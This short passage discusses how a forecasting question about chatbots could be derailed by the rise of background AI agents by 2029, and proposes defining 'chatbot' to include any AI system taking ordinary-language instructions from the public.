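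Even the word "chatbot" may be outdated by the deadline. By 2029 many people may mostly use AI agents that book appointments and answer email in the background, with little conversation. If Congress then gave researchers data on what agents do, the answer to a forecasting question about chatbots could depend on whether an agent counts as one. The question can avoid this problem if it defines "chatbot" now to include any AI system that takes instructions from a member of the public in ordinary language.
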